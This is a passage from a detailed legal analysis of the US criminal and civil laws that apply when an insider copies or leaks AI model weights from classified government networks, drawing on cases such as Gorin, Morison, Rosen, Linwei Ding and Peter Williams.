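Money matters more for weights than for most secrets, because a buyer might pay a great deal for them. Section 793 makes a convicted person forfeit what a foreign government or foreign political or military group paid, but not what an American company paid. To take that money, prosecutors would need another statute or a fine. Federal law normally caps an individual's felony fine at $250,000, but a court can instead impose up to twice the gain or loss from the crime, which for a frontier model could in theory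 be billions of dollars.

Prosecutors also have ten years to bring charges under section 793, compared with five for most federal crimes. The extra time helps when nobody notices the copying for a long time because the original files are still in place.

### How courts define national defense information

Congress did not define "information relating to the national defense", so the definition comes from a few cases about spies, leakers and lobbyists, none of which involved an AI model.

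In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court set the outer limits of what information the Act protects. Mihail Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid a civilian investigator for US Naval Intelligence for the contents of more than fifty reports, mostly about Japanese activities on the West Coast, including some on the movements of fishing boats. The Court rejected his argument that the Act protected only the places and things it listed, such as ships and forts. It adopted the government's description of national defense as "a generic concept of broad connotations", which covers the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness". The reports qualified because they gave a detailed picture of US counterespionage. The Court left juries to decide whether particular information fits the definition.

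Four years later, a federal appeals court in New York narrowed the category. Edmund Heine, a former Ford manager, had sent reports on the American aircraft industry to Germany through the Volkswagen company. He gathered the information from magazines, technical catalogs, letters to manufacturers and conversations with factory workers. In *United States v. Heine* (Hand, 1945), the court threw out his espionage conviction because the information was lawfully available to anyone willing to collect it, and no public authority had ordered or even suggested that the manufacturers withhold it. Judge Hand wrote that the armed services consent to the spread of information "by what they do not seek to suppress" as much as by what they publish.

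The modern test comes from the prosecution of Samuel Loring Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who gave Secret photographs to *Jane's Defence Weekly*. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morison* (1988). It approved an instruction that told jurors to look for two things:

- **Potential damage.** Disclosure could harm the United States or help one of its enemies.
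- **Closely held.** The material has not become public and is not available to the general public.

The court rejected Morison's arguments that prosecutors should have to show actual damage and that section 793 applies only to spies. The law covers disclosure to anyone not entitled to the material, including a magazine.

In 2006, Judge T.S. Ellis III applied these tests to people outside the government. Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, were accused of conspiring to pass on defense information they heard from officials. Ellis refused to dismiss the case and concluded that the government can punish outsiders for "unauthorized receipt and deliberate retransmission" of such information, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. A rival company's employee who bought file (b) and passed it on could therefore face charges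 along with the administrator.

Ellis also required more proof when the information was spoken rather than written. Prosecutors had to show that the lobbyists acted in bad faith and created a genuine risk to national security, according to *National security trumps First Amendment espionage case* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006).

Classification is useful evidence on all these points, but a jury cannot find that information relates to the national defense just because an official classified it. Aaron notes that prosecutors have to explain why the government kept it secret. Unclassified information can also qualify if the government protects it in some other way. The Congressional Research Service found that, in practice, courts seem to defer to the executive branch on what information qualifies.

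### Proving what is in file (b)

File (b) easily passes the closely held test because the agency made it from Secret reports and it exists only on a Secret network. Prosecutors would find it harder to show a jury that two terabytes of numbers relate to the national defense and could do damage.

Prosecutors could do this by putting the same questions to file (b) and to the untouched base weights, such as the maximum depth of the submarine mentioned earlier. If file (b) gave the Secret figure in 60 tries out of 100 and the base model gave it in 2, the agency's training would be by far the most likely explanation. The defense would point to the 40 wrong answers and argue that a buyer could not tell which figure was right. That might reduce the apparent damage, but an adversary would still value a source that is right more often than not.

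Prosecutors may not even need to extract a particular secret from the weights, because section 793 covers documents "relating to" the national defense, not only those that contain a specific secret. The reports in *Gorin* mattered partly because they revealed whom Naval Intelligence was watching. File (b) might similarly show which foreign units an agency follows closely, because the model in it answers questions about those units much better than the base model does.

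A defense lawyer could also argue that weights are not a "document" or "writing", since nobody can read them. (Section 793 also lists a "model", but Congress had physical replicas in mind.) If the weights counted as intangible information instead, prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. They do not have to prove this for documents, including, according to Aaron, those stored electronically. Winning the argument would still help the administrator little. In a 2012 ruling on John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, a judge held that prosecutors can largely infer a cleared person's reason to believe this from the fact that the information is classified.

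The new form of the information should not be an obstacle either. General David Petraeus pleaded guilty under section 1924 in 2015 over personal notebooks in which he had written classified information, even though nobody had marked the notebooks as classified.

The main dispute is likely to be over what the administrator knew. To keep defense information "willfully", a person must know that they have it and that its nature makes it illegal to keep. Carelessness is not enough. Martin had taken a huge volume of material, and he argued that prosecutors also had to prove he knew he had each of the 20 documents they charged, but the court disagreed. By that reasoning, the administrator would not need to know which reports the agency used for training, or that the model had learned the submarine's depth. Knowing that the agency had trained the copied model on Secret reports should be enough.

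An administrator who did not know even that much has a real defense. If the engineers who made file (b) gave it an ordinary software name and no marking, the administrator could claim to have thought it was another copy of the commercial model. That mistake is plausible while agencies have no published rule on marking weights. A clear label on the file, a training record and a signed nondisclosure agreement would make the claim much harder to believe. Any attempt to hide the copying would have the same effect. In *Morison*, prosecutors relied on the analyst's efforts to conceal the photographs' Secret status and prevent anyone from tracing the theft.

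Section 1924 avoids some of these problems. Prosecutors would have to prove that file (b) contained classified information, that the administrator knowingly removed it without authority, and that the administrator meant to keep it somewhere unauthorized. They would not have to prove willfulness or explain how the file relates to the national defense, but the maximum sentence is half as long.

### Can the secret file behind a public product be defense information?

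Section 1924 would not cover file (a) if the base weights are unclassified. Its definition includes information that the government merely "possessed", so who controls the weights matters less here than under the executive order. But someone must still have determined, under a law or executive order, that the information needs protection, and putting the file on a Secret server does not count as that determination.

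If an official classified the base weights anyway, on a doubtful reading of "control", the administrator could have trouble challenging that decision in court. In *Scarbeck v. United States* (1962), a federal appeals court refused to let a State Department employee argue that officials should not have classified the documents he gave to Polish agents. Another appeals court reached a similar result under section 798 in *United States v. Boyce* (1979). Neither case involved section 1924, whose wording gives a defendant some room to argue that an improper classification decision does not count.

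If nobody has classified the base weights, prosecutors would have to show that they are national defense information. Courts could go either way.

The argument that the weights are national defense information starts with *Gorin*'s broad definition. The military uses the model for intelligence and planning, which are related to national preparedness. In *Heine*, Hand considered a narrower reading under which the Act would cover things made only for defense, plus things "of ambiguous use", such as coal and food, that someone had already collected or prepared for the armed services. A commercial model installed on SIPRNet fits the second category fairly well.

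The weights also seem to pass both parts of the *Morison* test. The public cannot get the file, and a foreign government with a copy could do the kinds of damage described earlier, even if it already pays for the public service. The *Morison* instruction does not specify who must hold the information closely, so a prosecutor could argue that a company's secrecy is enough.

The other side would argue that a developer guarding its weights for commercial reasons alone is in much the same position as the aircraft manufacturers in *Heine*. Those were private companies that made some planes for the military, and the government had not told them to keep quiet. Aaron describes the test as whether information is closely held "by the government", and the government does not decide who gets a commercial developer's weights. If the company is free to publish them, it is difficult to call them a government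 secret.

But *Heine* is an imperfect precedent for the administrator. Heine used sources open to everyone, including facts that manufacturers gave out willingly, while the administrator took something the developer was trying hard to hide. Hand also held that arranging and condensing public information does not turn it into defense information, and a model trained on public text in some sense condenses that text. But the developer's computation also gave the model abilities that no reader could get by collecting the same web pages.

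A better objection is that the prosecution's theory covers far too much. The Pentagon runs commercial operating systems and databases whose source code is secret, and flaws in that code could help an enemy. If all of it were national defense information, an ordinary software thief could face espionage charges. Hand warned against readings with "extravagant and absurd consequences", and the prosecution's reading seems to have them.

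The phrase "not entitled to receive it" is also hard to apply to unclassified weights. In *Morison*, the Fourth Circuit answered the complaint that the phrase is vague by pointing to the classification rules, which specify who may see what. Those rules don't specify who may receive unclassified weights. The developer's foreign engineers work with the same numbers every day, and it would be strange if each of them were receiving defense information illegally.

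The ordinary base weights of a commercial model are probably not national defense information. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the government had told the developer to protect the weights for security reasons, whether in a contract or by regulation. The Commerce Department did something like this in January 2025, when it issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced private weights, but it announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Prosecutors would also have a stronger case for a version such as Claude Gov, especially if an agency specified how the developer should train it. They would have no case if the developer had published the weights.

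The charge could also depend on who receives the weights. Section 794 does not require that the recipient be "not entitled" to the information, so prosecutors would avoid that problem if the administrator gave base weights to a foreign intelligence service. They would still have to prove that the weights relate to the national defense, but the jury would be deciding that question about someone who had knowingly helped a foreign power. Depending on how the court applies the same unsettled definition, the administrator could face no espionage charge or a possible life sentence.

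### Secrets at trial

A public trial can spread the secrets that the defendant took. Before 1980, defendants sometimes threatened to reveal classified information in court unless the government dropped the charges, a tactic known as graymail. Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA), which makes the parties deal with such evidence before trial, mostly in closed hearings:

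1. The judge issues an order protecting any classified material that the defense receives, and may let prosecutors hand over summaries in place of the originals.
2. The defense gives written notice of the classified information it expects to reveal.
3. The judge decides which of that information is relevant and admissible.
4. Prosecutors may offer a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of certain facts. The judge must accept it if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defense.
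5. If the judge rejects the substitute and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the judge can dismiss some or all of the charges. The government can appeal before the trial starts.

This procedure suits documents better than weights, because prosecutors can black out half a page of a report but not half of the information in a model. They could summarize what their testers extracted from file (b) and choose the least sensitive facts for the jury. The defense would then want to run the file itself, to check whether the secrets come out only rarely or whether the base model produces them too. That would require an expert with a security clearance and an approved computer with enough chips, and the expert could extract much more than prosecutors had planned to discuss.

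The *Rosen* case shows how long these disputes can last. Ellis (2007), in *U.S. v. Rosen*, was already considering the government's second request to use summaries and substitutions. Prosecutors also wanted to use the "silent witness rule", under which witnesses refer to classified passages only by code or page number and jurors read them, so the public never hears them. Ellis (2009), in *U.S. v. Rosen*, let the defense call J. William Leonard, a former head of ISOO, as an expert on classification. The blog emptywheel called the decision a disaster for the prosecution in *The AIPAC Prosecution Suffers A Crippling Blow* (2009). The government dropped the case in May 2009, almost three years after Ellis had refused to dismiss it.

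An expert like Leonard could also help the administrator by testifying that no published rule assigns a classification level to trained weights, and that agencies often classify too much. Prosecutors might try to avoid that debate by charging only section 1924 and proving that an official had classified the source reports. Aaron thinks they could perhaps prove that without showing the jury the information, but cautions that nobody has tested this approach and that it might not persuade a jury.

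CIPA protects only classified information. If the trial concerned unclassified base weights, the developer would have to rely on other court orders to keep the weights out of public view.

### Vagueness and good motives

Critics have complained for decades that the Act is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Judge Ellis cited descriptions of it as "impenetrable" but upheld it. Courts usually answer that the required state of mind makes up for the broad wording. In *Gorin*, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed to the requirement that the defendant intend, or have reason to expect, injury to the United States or an advantage for a foreign nation. Ellis relied partly on the word "willfully", according to the Knight Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Rosen et al* (2006).

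That answer works well for file (b). Morison lost his vagueness argument partly because he was an experienced intelligence officer who had agreed in writing to follow the secrecy rules, and most insiders at the hosts have had similar training. The answer works less well for file (a), because an administrator's training would suggest that an unclassified commercial product is not a national secret, so a court might find that the Act gave no fair warning.

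Congress has not clarified the wording. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code, as of June 2026 it had last amended section 793 in 1996, when it added a definition of "State" to the forfeiture rule.

The Act also has no public-interest defense. If the administrator gave file (b) to a journalist to prove that the agency had trained it on illegally collected messages, a good motive might shorten the sentence but would not make the disclosure lawful. Morison argued that the First Amendment protected leaks to the press, and the Fourth Circuit replied that the Amendment does not shield an employee who steals secret files. Sections 798 and 1924 make an exception for giving information to Congress, but section 793 does not. An administrator worried about how an agency trains its models would be much safer reporting the concern to an inspector general, who can investigate without anyone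 copying the weights.

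## What crimes apply if the weights are not classified?

An administrator who sells file (a), the base weights, to a rival company can go to prison for up to ten years for theft of trade secrets. If the administrator takes the file for a foreign government, the crime is economic espionage and the maximum is 15 years. Neither offense requires prosecutors to prove that the file is classified or relates to the national defense. But both depend on whom the thief meant to benefit, so an administrator who publishes the weights out of conviction, or to show off, may have committed neither. Other federal crimes cover some of these cases, but none covers every host insider.

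### The two trade-secret offenses

Congress created both offenses in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which is separate from the Espionage Act of 1917. Each requires that the information be a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly steal, copy, send, receive or possess it without authorization. They differ mainly in what the defendant must intend or know, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

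To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a "foreign government, foreign instrumentality, or foreign agent" (*18 U.S.C. § 1831. Economic espionage*). An instrumentality is an organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, so a state-run laboratory would count. The maximum fine for an individual has been $5 million since 2013, when Congress raised it from $500,000.

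Section 1832, in the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*, has no foreign element. Instead, prosecutors must prove three other things:

- The defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.
- The defendant intended or knew that this would injure an owner of the secret.
- The secret relates to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce.

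Private weights fit the definition of a trade secret well. The definition covers scientific and technical information however it is stored, so a defendant gains nothing by arguing that weights are not a document. The information must also have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot easily work it out. Unlike published weights, the weights of a model sold only as an online service clearly have such value.

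The commerce requirement used to be a bigger obstacle to prosecution. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the secret had to relate to a product "produced for or placed in" commerce. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied source code from the bank's high-speed trading system. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out his conviction because the bank used the system only internally and never meant to sell it. Congress changed the wording later that year. The older wording would have protected AI developers poorly, since many of them sell a model's answers without selling the model itself.

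Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalties. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), another appeals court held that prosecutors charging an attempt or conspiracy do not have to prove that the information really was a trade secret. An administrator who tried to sell the weights to an undercover FBI agent could therefore be guilty even if the agent never received a genuine file.

### Who has to benefit

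Section 1832 clearly covers a sale of file (a) to an American competitor. The administrator wants money, the competitor wants a model it did not pay to develop, and both know the sale will hurt the developer. The administrator can also be the one who benefits, for example by starting a company that runs on the stolen model.

A gift to a foreign intelligence service falls under section 1831, because the benefit to the foreign government does not have to be economic. In an early ruling on the Google engineer Linwei Ding, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that it could also be "reputational, strategic, or tactical" (Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025)). He added that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft or received anything. A sale to a private company abroad is ordinary trade-secret theft unless the administrator intends or knows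 that a foreign government will also benefit.

If the administrator takes the drive home and leaves it in a drawer with no plan for it, neither section applies. That changes once the administrator decides to sell it, because both sections also cover anyone who possesses a secret knowing that someone took it without authorization.

The larger gap concerns people who want no money and have no foreign sponsor. An administrator might post the weights online because they believe no company should control such a model, or to impress strangers on a forum. An archived manual for federal prosecutors, the Justice Department's *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, states that a person who takes a trade secret without intending anyone to gain economically "cannot be prosecuted under § 1832".

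Such a leak happened in January 2024, when an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on a public website. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The leaker was thus in the same position as the administrator in the example, an insider at an organization to which the developer had given its weights. Mensch's description does not suggest that the employee was trying to get rich.

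A jury can infer what people intend from what they know will happen, so prosecutors could argue that anyone who posts a valuable model intends to benefit the companies they know will use it for free. The wording of Section 1832 makes this argument harder. The defendant must have intended or known that the owner would be harmed, but must have intended the economic benefit. This difference suggests that Congress deliberately left knowledge out of the benefit requirement.

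Knowledge is enough under section 1831, so prosecutors could argue instead that the leaker knew foreign governments would download the file. That argument also looks weak under Chhabria's approach in Ding's case. He required proof of a benefit to the Chinese government itself, not just to China as a country. Knowing that anyone in the world can download a file seems even further from meeting that standard. A leaker who hoped the leak would lead to a job offer would be easier to convict under section 1832, if prosecutors could find a message showing that hope.

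### Reasonable measures when someone else holds the file

Information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A defense lawyer would point out that the developer gave its most valuable file to another organization and, in a case like Anthropic's, could not see what happened to it afterward.

Delivering the weights should not by itself end their protection as a trade secret. Companies routinely share secrets with suppliers and customers who must keep them confidential, and courts require only reasonable precautions. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the economic espionage conviction of Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer who had kept papers on the space shuttle at home for China's benefit. Boeing had not locked up the papers, but the court considered its guards, identity checks, training and confidentiality agreements sufficient.

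A Secret network has stronger protections than most company offices. The developer did not build them, but it took a precaution by choosing a host with guards, cleared staff and monitored servers. The Economic Espionage Act also defines an owner as anyone with title to the secret or a license in it. Read literally, this makes an agency or integrator with a license an owner too, so its own security measures count. No court seems to have applied this to AI weights.

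The weights are more likely to lose legal protection as a secret because of the contract than because of poor security in the server room. If the developer's license lets the agency pass the weights to other contractors without requiring them to keep the weights secret, a court could find that the developer had stopped protecting them. Giving the government unlimited rights would cause a similar problem. Delivering the software without marking its restrictions might too, because the developer may have trouble enforcing them later. A careful developer would make the agency bind every subcontractor and administrator to confidentiality, mark the files, and limit who may copy them. Those steps would also help prove that the administrator knew the file was secret.

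### Lawful government activity

Section 1833 exempts "otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government entity from both offenses. If an agency orders its administrator to copy the weights to a second server, the administrator commits no trade-secret crime, even if the developer would have objected. It is less clear whether an activity that breaches the license is still "otherwise lawful". But that dispute is between the agency and the developer, and prosecutors are unlikely to charge an employee who followed instructions.

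The exemption does not cover an administrator who takes a copy home privately, because using the agency's computer does not by itself make the copying an activity of the agency. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a contractor's employee who copies weights at an agency's request, since the text mentions only government entities. Even if it does not, the request would make it difficult to prove that the employee acted without authorization.

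Section 1833 also protects whistleblowers. A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An administrator who believed a developer had trained its model on illegally obtained data could use this protection. Publishing the weights or giving them to a journalist would not qualify.

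### Linwei Ding

The Ding case is the closest precedent for an insider who steals AI technology, although Ding took documents about Google's computers, not model weights. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains large models. In May 2022 he began copying information from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to the government's count in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

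Meanwhile, a Chinese startup discussed making Ding its chief technology officer, and he spent five months in China, where he took part in meetings to raise money for it. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer (the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

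Prosecutors first indicted Ding in March 2024. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment*, from February 2025, divided the stolen material into seven categories, such as the designs of Google's chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. It charged him under both sections for each category, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage. A jury found him guilty on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). The FBI called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI.

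Chhabria overturned half of that verdict less than seven months later. In June, he upheld the theft convictions because he saw "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On August 20, he acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts. He wrote that no evidence at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government, and that by late 2023 Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

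Part of the problem was that most of the evidence about Chinese government bodies dated from September 2023 or later, after Ding had finished uploading. Prosecutors argued that the December download was part of the same crime, but Chhabria told them at a June hearing that they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft. Prosecutors could avoid this mistake in a case against the administrator. If the administrator copied file (a) out of curiosity in January and sent it to a foreign ministry in June, they could charge the sending, which section 1831 covers separately, and would not need to prove what the administrator was thinking in January.

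Ding's sentence was also far below the maximum, which was 70 years for the seven theft counts alone. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, then two years of supervised release, and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

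The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, tie punishment for theft largely to financial loss. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that Ding had not meant to cause a loss, so the proper range was zero to six months. They asked for three months of home confinement and cited Chhabria's own finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup going (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Chhabria considered six months too little for the seriousness of the crime and went above the range (Rosen, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, Infobae, 2026).

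An administrator who copies base weights and gets caught before anyone uses them could make the same argument, since the developer still has its model and its customers. The guidelines let a judge estimate the loss from what the secret cost to develop, which for a frontier model would be enormous. But Google's chips were also expensive to develop, and Ding's sentencing range still did not exceed six months.

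Ding is appealing, and in October 2026 the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Prosecutors could also appeal the acquittal, though the standard is demanding (The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

Economic espionage can bring long sentences when prosecutors prove the foreign link. In 2014 Walter Liew got 15 years in prison in a case over DuPont's method for making white pigment, which he had sold to companies controlled by the Chinese government. But in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped the related case against one of the buyers, the state-owned Pangang Group, after 15 years (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*).

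### Peter Williams

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defense contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for governments. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. Trenchant meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies (the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*). Williams sold them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, under written contracts.

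In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, each carrying up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 or twice the gain or loss (Insurance Journal, 2025). In February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods (Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026)). The court left restitution to a later hearing. On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury Department sanctioned the broker and its owner (Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*).

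Williams's prison term was more than seven times as long as Ding's, although the surviving charges against both men were under section 1832 and Ding had five more counts. The obvious difference is that Williams found a buyer. He admitted to an estimated loss of $35 million, while the judge in Ding's case accepted a guideline range based on almost no loss. Williams also pleaded guilty, which normally shortens a sentence, so the gap would probably have been wider if both men had gone to trial.

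### Why not charge Williams with espionage?

Williams sold tools made for the US government and its allies to a broker that openly advertised the Russian government as a customer. That sounds more like espionage than a dispute over company secrets. Prosecutors probably had several reasons to choose section 1832 anyway, though these are inferences from the charges and the law.

The tools may not have been classified. The Justice Department called them "sensitive and protected", which is not how it usually describes classified material. Williams's nationality is also weak evidence that they were unclassified, because he could not have held an ordinary American clearance, though an Australian one could have let him see some allied secrets. If the tools were unclassified, prosecutors using the Espionage Act would have had to argue that a company's unclassified product is national defense information.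 That argument is uncertain, and a case about base weights would also depend on it.

Economic espionage would have been easier to prove against Williams than against Ding, because Operation Zero's advertising made it hard for Williams not to know who might benefit. Still, Operation Zero is a private firm, and his lawyers could have argued that he cared only about the money. That argument is no defense to a charge under section 1832, because by making it they would practically concede the economic motive that prosecutors have to prove.

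A trial might also have exposed the tools. Prosecutors would have to describe an exploit to prove that it matters to national defense, and even a general description might help a foreign government find the flaw. The Economic Espionage Act requires judges to protect trade secrets during a case, but a guilty plea protects them better. The two counts also allowed up to 20 years, far more than the judge imposed, so a heavier charge might not have changed the sentence much.

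Other cases follow the same pattern. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, including technology that the US government uses to detect nuclear missile launches. According to the Justice Department, he pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets and received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. If an administrator sold base weights from a classified network, prosecutors would probably look to section 1832 first, even if the buyer and the setting made the case look like espionage.

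### Crimes that do not require an economic motive

The **Trade Secrets Act**, 18 U.S.C. 1905, comes closest to covering ideological leaks. It makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authorization, trade secrets they learned on the job, whatever their motive. A civil servant who posted file (a) online would almost certainly violate it. But the maximum prison term is one year, along with a fine and loss of the job. The law covers disclosure but not copying, so it does not apply to someone who copies the weights to a drive and keeps it in a drawer. Its biggest limit is that it generally does not apply to contractors' employees, who run many of the servers. It does cover a few of them, such as private-company employees on loan to an agency under a formal exchange program.

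A **computer fraud** charge may apply to someone who copies files from a server. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030, covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people exceed their access only when they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off-limits to them. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. The Court found that he had not exceeded his access because he was entitled to use the database, even though department policy forbade using it for that purpose.

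For an administrator with full control of the model server, that is nearly a complete defense, because the weights were not off-limits to them and a corrupt purpose does not change that. The law would still apply to an administrator who used a colleague's password or broke into a storage area closed to them. The maximum sentence would then be five years, because the information is worth more than $5,000. The Court expressly left open whether a written policy is enough to put files off-limits or a technical barrier is required. Until courts settle that, a host that wants this law to cover administrators who copy the weights should use technical barriers to block their access, not just forbid copying.

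**Theft of government property**, 18 U.S.C. 641, carries up to ten years in prison if the property is worth more than $1,000. It covers anyone who steals a "record" or "thing of value" of the United States, or who sells or gives it away without authority, so a leaker does not need an economic motive. Prosecutors also convicted Morison, the naval analyst, under this law over the Secret photographs.

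The Navy owned those photographs, but the developer owns the base weights. Prosecutors would argue that the agency paid for its copy and controls it. The defense would answer that the government owns only a license to run the model, and that the agency still has both the license and the file. Courts also disagree about whether information by itself can be a thing of value under this law. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that an agency's confidential plans for a regulation were not a thing of value, partly because they had no value to the agency as property. A frontier model has obvious market value, but most of that value belongs to the developer.

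The charge would be much stronger if the administrator took the agency's own disk, which is plainly government property. It would also be much stronger if the agency had commissioned the model, because the law also covers property "made or being made under contract" for the United States, or if the file were (b), because it would then contain the results of the agency's own training.

**Wire fraud**, 18 U.S.C. 1343, carries up to 20 years in prison. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court treated a newspaper's confidential business information as property that a reporter could take by fraud. Prosecutors could argue that an administrator who promised to protect the weights while planning to steal them also took property by fraud. They would need to prove a scheme to obtain the weights by deceit and a transmission across state lines or abroad. Carrying a drive out of the building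 is not a transmission, though a later upload might be enough.

### Export controls

Export offenses and wire fraud carry the longest maximum prison sentence in this group, 20 years. Export offenses also carry a fine of up to $1 million. These penalties apply to anyone who willfully sends a controlled item abroad without a required license. Motive does not matter, so export laws cover an administrator who gives weights to a foreign government out of sympathy.

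It is unclear whether weights need an export license. The Commerce Department abandoned a 2025 rule that would have required one for many exports of the weights of private models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No replacement rule for weights appears to be in force.

The general export rules still apply. They allow unpublished commercial technology that is on no control list to go to most countries without a license, but require one for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, for companies on the government's restricted lists, and for certain military and weapons uses. An administrator who sent base weights to a restricted Chinese laboratory could commit an export crime, while one who sent the same file to a startup in France probably would not. Weights that a developer designed specifically for a military purpose might fall under the stricter rules for arms exports, which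 have the same maximum penalty.

Prosecutors must also prove that the administrator knew the export was illegal. This is easier to prove if the administrator smuggled the file to Iran than if they posted it on a public website, because they might not have thought about exports when posting it.

### Service members

Military law covers more conduct than civilian law, but it applies to only some of the people at the hosts. Article 123 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice applies to a service member who accesses a government computer "with an unauthorized purpose" and obtains classified or other protected information. Because the article covers access for an unauthorized purpose, a uniformed administrator could not rely on *Van Buren*. Prosecutors would have to show that unclassified weights are protected information, which would be fairly easy if the government had designated them as controlled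 unclassified information.

Article 92 is simpler still. It punishes violations of lawful general orders and regulations, such as a rule against connecting private drives to a Secret network. Prosecutors would not have to prove the weights' value, who owns them or what the service member meant to do with them. It is one of the few offenses here that covers a copy that is kept but never used or shared. A civilian contractor who did the same thing would not face a court-martial, except in a few wartime situations.

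### The offenses compared

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Who can commit it | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Knowingly taking, copying, sending or possessing a trade secret, with intent or knowledge that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone | 15 years; $5 million |
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | The same acts, with intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intent or knowledge that an owner will suffer | Anyone | 10 years; $250,000 or twice the gain or loss |
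| Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) | Disclosing a trade secret learned on the job, without legal authorization | Federal employees and a few others | 1 year; $100,000; loss of the job |
| Computer fraud (18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2)) | Obtaining information from a computer, or a part of one, that is off-limits to the defendant | Anyone without a right to access the files | 5 years for information worth more than $5,000 |
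| Theft of government property (18 U.S.C. 641) | Stealing a record or thing of value of the United States, or disposing of it without authority | Anyone | 10 years if it is worth more than $1,000 |
| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | A scheme to obtain property by deceit, with a transmission across state lines or abroad | Anyone | 20 years |
| Export offenses (50 U.S.C. 4819; 22 U.S.C. 2778) | Willfully exporting a controlled item without a required license | Anyone | 20 years; $1 million |
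| Military computer offense (Article 123) | Accessing a government computer for an unauthorized purpose and obtaining protected information | Service members | 5 years; dishonorable discharge |
| Violating a general order (Article 92) | Breaking a lawful general order or regulation | Service members | 2 years; dishonorable discharge |

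## What can a developer recover through contracts and civil suits?

A developer whose base weights leak from a classified network can usually sue someone, but it will probably recover only a small part of the weights' value. The administrator has too little money, the host has probably capped its liability, and the government allows few suits against itself that would cover a theft. The developer would do much better if an American company had bought the weights, because that company might be able to pay and a court could order it to stop using them.

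### Who promised to protect the weights?

The developer's contract is with an agency, a cloud provider or an integrator. The administrator is not a party to it, so the developer cannot sue the administrator for breaking it. The administrator has probably signed confidentiality agreements, but with organizations other than the developer.

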